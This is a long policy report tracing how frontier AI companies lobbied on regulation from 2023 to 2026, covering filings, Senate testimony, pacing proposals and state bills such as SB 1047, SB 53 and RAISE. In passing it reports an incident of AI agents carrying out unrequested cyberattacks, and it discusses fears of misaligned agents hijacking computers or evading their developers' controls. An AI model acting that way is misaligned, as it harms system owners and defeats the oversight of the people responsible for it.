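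In the filing, OpenAI wrote little about danger from American models. One item in a list of things the government might do for companies was to supply tools and intelligence against risks that frontier models make worse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI devoted far more space to the risks of relying on DeepSeek, which the Chinese government could compel to manipulate its models. Nothing in the filing resembled the "possibility of existential risk" that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had described in 2023.

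OpenAI was also a little bolder about AGI with officials than with the public. In the filing, it wrote of the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI". In the corresponding sentence of its public announcement that day, OpenAI (2025) wrote "AI as it advances" instead.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google was the most open about wanting officials to worry less about AI's risks. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), it complained that AI policymaking had "for too long" paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do. It welcomed the new administration's efforts to change this.

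The complaint is hard to reconcile with the statement on extinction that Google DeepMind's chief executive signed in 2023, unless Google thought the risk was real but governments were addressing it badly. Parts of the filing support that reading. Google called it "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google had also preferred existing agencies to a new regulator in 2023, so its position had changed less than OpenAI's.

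But the filing would have left officials with few ways to act on what those evaluations found. Google wanted the evaluations to be voluntary. It wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models with a "unified national framework," but did not say what duties the framework would contain. It also said governments should "generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on model development, and that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

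Google also proposed that other countries accept the tests a company does with its home government instead of running their own. An American developer would then have faced optional tests at home and no additional tests in any country that agreed.

Google objected to mandatory disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections. This objection did not rule out a narrow transparency rule, but Google did not propose one. It was content with the technical reports that developers already published voluntarily.

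Meta devoted most of its submission to defending openly released models, which anyone can download and adapt. It argued that export controls on such models would take the United States out of the race and let Chinese companies set the standard. Platformer pointed out that the submission did not mention that researchers had used Llama, Meta's own open model, to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta was also silent on catastrophic risk, but this is weak evidence that it was muting its concerns, because its leaders had never shared that fear.

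In 2023, Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license highly capable models, but PYMNTS's summary of its 2025 filing doesn't mention licensing. The summary lists requests for a modern electricity grid, data centers, public data to train on, and laws against deepfake fraud, which target people who misuse AI.

### What Amodei told foreign-policy experts

On 10 March, four days after Anthropic filed, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank whose members include many current and former officials. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. This claim was much bolder than the filing's and easier to check, because its deadline was so close. Amodei also warned that foreign spies were probably after AI companies' technical secrets, and he wanted the government to help protect them.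 He said some of these secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code.

Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were due to meet administration officials and congressional Republicans that same week. An unnamed source told Axios (2025) that the two would see members of the House's China and foreign affairs committees and wanted to stress export controls and a firm stance towards China. These were their plans, and they may have raised other subjects. Still, the report is one of the few accounts of what a frontier developer meant to tell officials in private, and it matches the emphasis of the filing.

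Anthropic seems to have chosen arguments that this audience would accept. Platformer compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because it presented AI risks in the language of national security. (The newsletter's author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic.) The approach kept biological weapons on the agenda, but it suited dangers from enemies or criminals better than dangers from the technology itself. The filing offered little on the possibility that developers might lose control of a model, beyond a proposed study of how to ensure "sufficient control" over highly autonomous models.

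### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", alongside Brad Smith of Microsoft and the chief executives of AMD, which makes chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The committee's chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be to that race if the United States followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed" process of prior government approval for AI. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous".

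Altman's 2025 criticism of prior government approval came two years after he had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, but he was answering a different question. In 2023 Senator Kennedy invited witnesses to name their own reforms, and Altman chose licensing. In 2025 Cruz described an approval process as heavy-handed and asked how much damage it would do. Cruz had the EU's AI Act in mind, but the Act does not require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, so Altman was condemning something stricter than that law. A person could consistently want licences for a few very dangerous future systems and reject prior approval for AI in general.

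OpenAI's filing makes that charitable reading hard to sustain. Eight weeks earlier, the company had used the filing to describe its preferred federal policy at length, without a senator framing the question, and had not proposed mandatory approval at any level of capability. Altman's other answers also weaken the charitable reading. He told the committee that some policy was good but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. When Cruz raised a ten-year pause on state AI laws, which Congress would fight over that summer, Altman said he was unsure what that meant but welcomed a single, light-touch federal approach.

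Microsoft, which had also supported licensing in 2023, changed more quietly. Smith's (2025) written testimony in *Winning the AI Race* opened by predicting that AI could become "the most useful tool for people ever invented", and compared it to electricity and machine tools.

### Readings of the whole consultation

Five filings out of 10,068 are a tiny sample, although they came from some of the companies with the most information to share. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), examined a wider set of submissions, combining close reading with natural language processing, which uses software to find patterns in text. It compared technology companies and venture capital firms with universities and civil society groups. It found that the private sector broadly favoured American leadership and light regulation but was "far from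 monolithic", while civil society put more weight on trust, accountability and reducing risk.

The developers' filings fit both parts of that finding. They disagreed sharply over chip exports. Anthropic wanted tighter limits, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries to be able to buy freely, and Google thought the Biden administration's rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. They disagreed much less about duties for developers, since none of them proposed an immediate one.

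Software that looks for themes has difficulty with a case like Anthropic's, and a simple word count shows why. Platformer counted uses of the word "safety" and reported one each in the filings of OpenAI and Google and none in Meta's. OpenAI's filing has three, but one is in the name of the AI Safety Institute and the others concern international standards bodies and "pro-growth" policies abroad, so the corrected count hardly shows more concern about risk. Anthropic also used the word almost only when naming the institute. Counting that word would therefore make Anthropic look much like its rivals, even though its filing discusses biological weapons in detail.

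Tran and colleagues studied comments on federal AI policy and found that over half of all commenters cited their own work. They concluded that any danger of information capture through comments lies with the few organisations that repeatedly cite themselves, not with industry as a whole. In Anthropic's filing, for example, five of the seven footnotes cite Anthropic's own publications or Amodei's essay, including the one that supports the claim about Claude and biological weapons. Officials could learn of that result only because Anthropic reported it, but they also relied on Anthropic to interpret it.

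The final plan gave the companies much of what they wanted. The plan was not binding, but the White House issued three executive orders with it that bind federal agencies, according to an analysis of the comments by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One order speeds up permits for data centers, another promotes exports of American AI, and the third concerns "woke AI" in government. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. This overlap is poor evidence that the filings changed anyone's mind, because the administration had made its preferences clear before it asked for comments.

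### Did the lobbyists distract, exaggerate and undermine?

Mark Brakel, who works on policy at the Future of Life Institute, accuses AI companies' lobbyists of distracting officials, exaggerating, and undermining action by the states. The institute lobbies for stricter rules, so Brakel is describing his opponents. The filings allow a partial test of each charge.

The charge about the states has the best support. OpenAI put preemption first among its proposals and named the kind of law it wanted to override. Google asked for preemption in general terms, and Meta complained about the cost of differing state rules. All three did this before any state had passed a law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. But Anthropic did not request preemption in its filing, so the charge does not hold for every developer.

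The record on exaggeration is mixed. OpenAI's claim that losing the freedom to train on copyrighted work would effectively end the AI race is hard to defend, because developers could pay for licences. Platformer called the idea absurd. The count of 781 bills was accurate but misleading. But both OpenAI and Anthropic played down the abilities of DeepSeek's R1 when alarm about it would have helped their case. Whether Anthropic exaggerated how close powerful AI was depends on what happened in 2026 and 2027.

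"Distraction" describes OpenAI's filing fairly well. The filing moved officials' attention from what American models might do to what China might do, even though OpenAI's own leaders had warned of extinction from AI. The word fits Google less well, because Google argued openly that officials had worried too much, and officials could judge that argument for themselves.

The charge that companies tried to keep officials from noticing danger is weakest against Anthropic, which asked them to hire experts, build classified facilities and look for danger in the company's own models. Testing capacity would also have made the government less dependent on developers for facts, including facts that might embarrass Anthropic. Google and OpenAI also supported government evaluations, though OpenAI tied them to relief from state law. None of the three proposals included an immediate requirement for developers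 to hand over their models. The safety institute that Anthropic wanted to preserve relied on voluntary agreements, so a developer with an alarming model could have declined to sign one.

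## Did companies begin to press for binding rules in 2026?

Anthropic began to press for binding rules in 2026. In June it asked for compulsory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and by the end of November its chief executive wanted an agency that could stop a model during training. OpenAI also began to call for limits on advanced AI, but its November proposal relied on agreement between companies. Between June and November, both companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

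### January: a warning from a company that wanted disclosure

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei set out to map AI's risks and begin a "battle plan" against them. He also wanted to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk.

The essay was cautious enough to please people who worry about overregulation. A commentary in Lawfare, a law and policy journal, approved of Amodei's view that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find a lack of danger. It also noted how often he wanted to spare smaller companies that do not work at the frontier.

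Early in 2026, Anthropic was still asking for transparency rules. It supported a disclosure bill in Illinois, after similar laws in California and New York. Amodei later said such modest requests "felt like all that was possible".

### June: tests, fines and a power to block

Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". He wrote that the evidence had changed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

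He used his forecast to argue for regulation. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thought AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in that time. He thought the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. His argument combined capability urgency and risk urgency, since he wanted rules soon because he thought powerful AI was near.

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A government agency, or private bodies authorised and inspected by the government, would evaluate the largest models. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but only because of the four risks the tests covered, which ranged from cyberattacks to automated research. He wanted safeguards against political favouritism in the use of that power. Developers would also have to protect their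 model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

Anthropic added figures in its Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but only at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Violators would pay civil penalties tied to their worldwide annual revenue, rising with repeated violations. A regulator could apply Anthropic's thresholds, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had exempted everything below a "significant capability threshold" that it never defined.

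Some details of the framework were softer than the essay suggested. Amodei wrote of mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Under the framework, as Anthropic summarized it, developers would test their own models and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the results. A reviewer can catch a badly run test but may not notice a danger that the company never tested for. Anthropic also wanted government to be able to "block or deter" a dangerous deployment, wording that would allow a law with fines but no power to stop a release. It suggested that legislators might start with a lighter approach.

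Anthropic did not want Congress to override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, states would keep control of everything outside the safety functions the federal law covered. A year earlier, OpenAI and Google had sought preemption of state laws without describing any binding duties to replace them.

Much of this was a return to Anthropic's position of July 2023, when Amodei told senators that models should have to pass safety tests before release. The penalties, the numerical thresholds and the explicit power to reverse a release were new. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, but he did not propose harsher rules because he did not think policy should get ahead of the dangers then emerging.

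### September: slowing the frontier

Three months later, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he attributed to AI increasingly building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

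He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had told senators that the biological risk that worried him most was two to three years away.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
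2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies. That is a request for a binding rule, close to mandatory outside testing. The second step is the strongest measure in the essay and reaches the top of the ladder. It is less clearly a request for law than the call for evaluators, because Amodei asked government mainly to support coordination between companies. He noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

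Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. With pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models were capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails.

He added that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Yet in July 2023 he had told senators that a slowdown might be necessary. The two statements are compatible if he meant then that safety tests would take time, and means now that slowing down is valuable in itself. Even so, his position on pace had changed much more than his position on testing.

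Employees of frontier companies had already used the word "pacing" in their July open letter. The following week, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined it as controlling when developers in a given country or group of countries build AI above a specified capability. The paper also responded to the objection that slowing American companies would let China win. It argued that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. That argument holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

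Two months after Amodei's essay, there was still no mechanism for applying the definition. Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant in practice, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if its supporters did not work out how to enforce it.

### Agreement from rivals and a White House accord

Altman replied to Amodei on the day the essay appeared. In a post that the software developer Manton Reece reproduced on his blog, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He promised to give independent evaluators the same employee-like access. The pledge was voluntary, and in the post he did not address Amodei's call for governments to require such access.

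Musk also responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf, who studies technology companies' manifestos, doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His doubt applies better to the agreement between companies than to the use of evaluators, which Amodei wanted governments to require.

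Later in September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The request's place on the ladder depends on whether countries would write the standards into law.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The accord's commitments are voluntary, as were the pledges of July 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

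Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

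Deadlines make the new pledges easier to check than those of 2023. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas it was hard to tell when a company had failed to "share information". But the government still cannot penalise a company that misses the date, and a company does not have to hold back a model when an auditor warns about it.

### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

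While Amodei was publishing essays, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine frontier companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

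Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. This fairly describes the bill's structure, which has independent evaluators and a power to block, but the condition for using that power was much narrower. In June, Anthropic had wanted government to act against models that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring that the harm be imminent.

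Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to try. The risk is significant, but officials might struggle to show that it is imminent, and the model might have been on sale for months by the time they could.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that passing the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law, and could forestall stronger regulation. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

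In September Amodei wrote that AI might soon cause catastrophic damage and that companies must slow down, but the draft bill his company was circulating would have let officials intervene only when disaster was close. A company may reasonably offer Congress a bill it thinks can pass, and even this draft asked for enforceable duties. But the gap matters because lawmakers were reading the draft while the public was reading the essays.

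### 30 November: five principles for a law

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a much stronger outline. He proposed five principles for legislation in Part 2 of his essay, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarised what each would require:

1. *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, because a model can go wrong or fall to thieves before release. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
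2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Government could block a release or stop a training run inside the company.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would work inside each company and check that its safety practices operate as described, much as bank examiners do.
4. *A speed limit.* A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors.
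5. *Pacing.* A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

For the fifth principle, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He preferred capability thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer, whereas a cap on computing power slows careful and careless developers alike. But with thresholds, somebody has to measure capability and decide which safeguards match it, while computing power is easier to count.

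Parekh, a technology commentator who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, thought the second and fifth principles together came close to "a license to train". Under them, an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent, which removes the main weakness of the October draft. This power also goes further than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, since Altman spoke mostly of tests before deployment. But Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions.

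He was also firmer about the states. He wrote that any federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also argued that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with both points but not with the essay's premise. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" by building carefully, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz thought Amodei asserted this more than he argued for it. If careful practice cannot make superhuman AI safe, a law that requires careful practice will not be enough, however strictly an agency enforces it.

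### OpenAI's answer the same day

Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on a perfectly aligned system, because something vastly beyond human understanding might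 also be beyond human control.

They suggested *perplexity* as a shared measure. It scores how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If a model gives the words that actually come next a typical probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores.

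Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number, which would help rival companies compare their models if they all used the same text. But a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their access to tools or their tendency to deceive. OpenAI partly allowed for this by suggesting that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

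Constantin found that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh found no role for government and no enforcement. Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a duty to prove safeguards before going further would constrain companies if someone set the threshold, though no company can break the rule until then.

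| | Amodei, 30 November | Altman and Brockman, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | How soon new models help to build their successors, and how capable models become without matching safeguards | How far AI's abilities exceed people's |
| What developers would have to do | Assess risks, submit to tests, admit evaluators and observe a waiting period | Show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold |
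| First limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days; an agency applies the capability thresholds | Not specified, but linked to whether people can monitor models |
| Who would enforce it | Government agencies, with help from licensed testers | Nobody named, according to Constantin and Parekh |
| Does it ask for a law? | Yes | No; it asks AI companies to agree |

Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should get. The difference is real, but Amodei's fifth principle also restricts capability. The two proposals differ more sharply on enforcement. Under OpenAI's version, nobody would have the authority to overrule a company that thought its safeguards were sufficient.

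OpenAI had been more specific about this in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected the world to need an international authority with inspection powers. The 2026 proposal returned to their concern about superintelligence, which by then looked much closer, but did not include such an authority.

OpenAI supported shared rules, arguing that they keep cautious companies from falling behind. It disclosed that it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That is a good argument for a law with inspections and penalties, which gives every company a reason to comply. Under a voluntary agreement, each company has to worry that another will cheat. Pachocki had argued that AI companies could not deal with the risks alone, and called for closer cooperation with governments, according to Outlook Business, an Indian magazine.

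### How much time would the speed limit buy?

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version of the waiting period it had proposed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei conceded that this was much less than he wanted the law to require. He argued that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately being used to develop the next one and gives human researchers time to study it. The wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

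Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Amodei's offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but now thought the figure was closer to 85, and he wanted the car to stop.

Häggström supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the levels he fears. Six 14-day waits under Anthropic's own rule would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. By that reckoning, the law might provide enough time, but Anthropic's rule would not.

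Even these totals are upper limits. During each wait, people and older models could continue the same research, so a 60-day wait would delay the next model by less than 60 days. The benefit would be greatest if new models were doing most of the research, which is the situation Amodei fears.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh noted in an earlier post. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to think its restraint would be very costly, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

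### Each proposal on the ladder

The table places the year's proposals by what they would limit and by whether anyone could enforce them.

| Date | Proposal | Rung | Request for a binding rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Anthropic's support for state disclosure laws | Transparency rules | Yes |
| June | Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Mandatory testing; power to block a release | Yes |
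| 12 September | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Embedded evaluators; limits on pace | Yes for evaluators; less clear for pace |
| 12 September | Altman's reply | Voluntary pledge | No |
| September | Altman at the Security Council | Shared standards | Only if countries make them law |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary pledges | No |
| October | Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation; power to block a release, with a narrow trigger | Yes |
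| 30 November | Amodei's five principles | Power to stop training; limits on pace | Yes |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's two principles | Limits on capability, by agreement | No |

Anthropic's forecasts became more urgent during the year, and its public requests became stronger rather than more muted, except in the October draft. OpenAI described far graver dangers in November than in its 2025 filing, so it was no longer leaving danger out. But its proposal from the same day still warned of danger without asking for binding rules.

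Asking for a law was also becoming riskier, because a company that asked for an agency in late 2026 had more reason than before to expect that it might get one. In 2023 Congress was unlikely to pass anything that OpenAI or Anthropic requested. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses, and Parekh noted that Senate Democrats were preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, and Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

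### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The White House Accord is a poor guide to how the other companies differ, because firms that disagree about almost everything else joined it. Google told the government in 2025 that it should generally not impose checkpoints on model development. Google could hire an auditor under the accord without changing that view, because the accord gives officials no power to stop a model.

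The accord was a larger change for Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement and had dismissed the fear behind it. By December 2026 the company had agreed to an internal safety team and an outside auditor. It could have agreed for commercial or political reasons, so this doesn't show that Meta's leaders now share the fear.

xAI's position is mostly Musk's. He welcomed Amodei's September essay and his company joined the accord, but approval of an essay commits a company to less than support for a bill does. Microsoft was not among the six companies in the December announcement, although it had agreed by May to let the Commerce Department's testing center examine its models before release. That agreement is voluntary too, and much weaker than the licensing regime Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

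Nvidia's main interest is selling chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei throughout the year about both China and open-source AI, according to Parekh. Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. But he chose capability thresholds over a cap on computing power, which suited Nvidia better because a cap would have directly reduced demand for its chips.

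## What did companies do when specific rules were proposed?

From 2023 onwards, legislators in Europe, three American states and the US Congress proposed specific rules for frontier AI. Of the developers, Anthropic took the positions closest to its own warnings about risk, although it criticised the strongest version of New York's law. OpenAI resisted most rules until late 2025 and endorsed several in 2026. Google and Meta opposed or lobbied against most of the measures they took a position on. Musk backed one strong bill in 2024.

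### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". While the EU was negotiating the Act in 2022 and 2023, developers wanted to know whether a general-purpose model would count as high-risk by itself, or only after somebody adapted it for a sensitive use such as screening job applicants.

According to a July 2025 table of company positions from the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued to EU officials in 2023 that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless adapted for specific uses. It also pushed to delay transparency requirements and limit developers' liability. Google wanted the duties to fall further down the supply chain, on businesses that build products from a model. Meta sought exemptions for open models. The institute found no public evidence about Anthropic's or xAI's position, but they may still have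 been involved.

Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency that same year. The two positions are partly consistent, since he told senators that existing models did not need licences. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to delay transparency requirements, which would have burdened it far less than licensing.

The final Act placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models instead of classing the models as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. In 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to help show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is weaker evidence of risk urgency than supporting a bill, because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code.

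### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was closer to what Altman and Amodei had requested in 2023. The bill would have required developers that spent more than $100 million to create a model to run safety tests, submit to outside audits and build in a way to shut the model down, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*.

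OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions" but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of the consequences for national security and competitiveness. That is a legitimate view, and Altman had earlier asked for a federal agency. But seven months later, in its filing for the AI Action Plan, the company asked the federal government for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws, so by then it was not asking either level of government for binding rules.

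Google and Meta also wrote letters criticising the bill. Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered "concerns". But Musk posted that California should "probably pass" the bill.

Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. Legislators then dropped a planned state regulator and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones. After these changes, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements (Fortune, 2024). It added that it was not certain, so the letter fell short of an endorsement. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's objections softened key provisions. Newsom vetoed the bill.

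### SB 53 and OpenAI's letter to the governor

California's next attempt, SB 53, required much less. It is a transparency rule that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it. Only after it passed did Meta call it a step in the right direction.

OpenAI tried to prevent California from imposing separate requirements. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) recommended avoiding "duplication and inconsistencies" with the rules of other democratic governments. It said it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, the Californian requirements can hardly have been unworkable. On its web page about the letter, OpenAI also argued that "patchwork regulations" would benefit Chinese companies,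 which were unlikely to obey state laws.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Eleven months later, OpenAI asked California to add rules to it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. This rule would cover incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

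By September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was listing SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This fairly describes OpenAI's position after the bill became law, but not its position in the August 2025 letter.

### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a very different version in December. The June version covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. It was far stricter than a disclosure rule. Companies would have had to follow a safety protocol, and could not have released a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

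Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, as City & State New York reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The final deal replaced the ban with a requirement to include a warning in the safety plan. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created a state office to oversee AI. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

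The final version also determines which companies it covers by their revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, instead of by their spending on computing power. A well-funded developer that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, would probably not be covered.

Anthropic's record on RAISE seems inconsistent because the company took positions on two versions of the bill. A September 2025 survey of companies' positions listed Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, as a critic of RAISE, but Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass it. Clark had criticised the June 2025 version, and Anthropic publicly supported the version Hochul signed three months after the survey.

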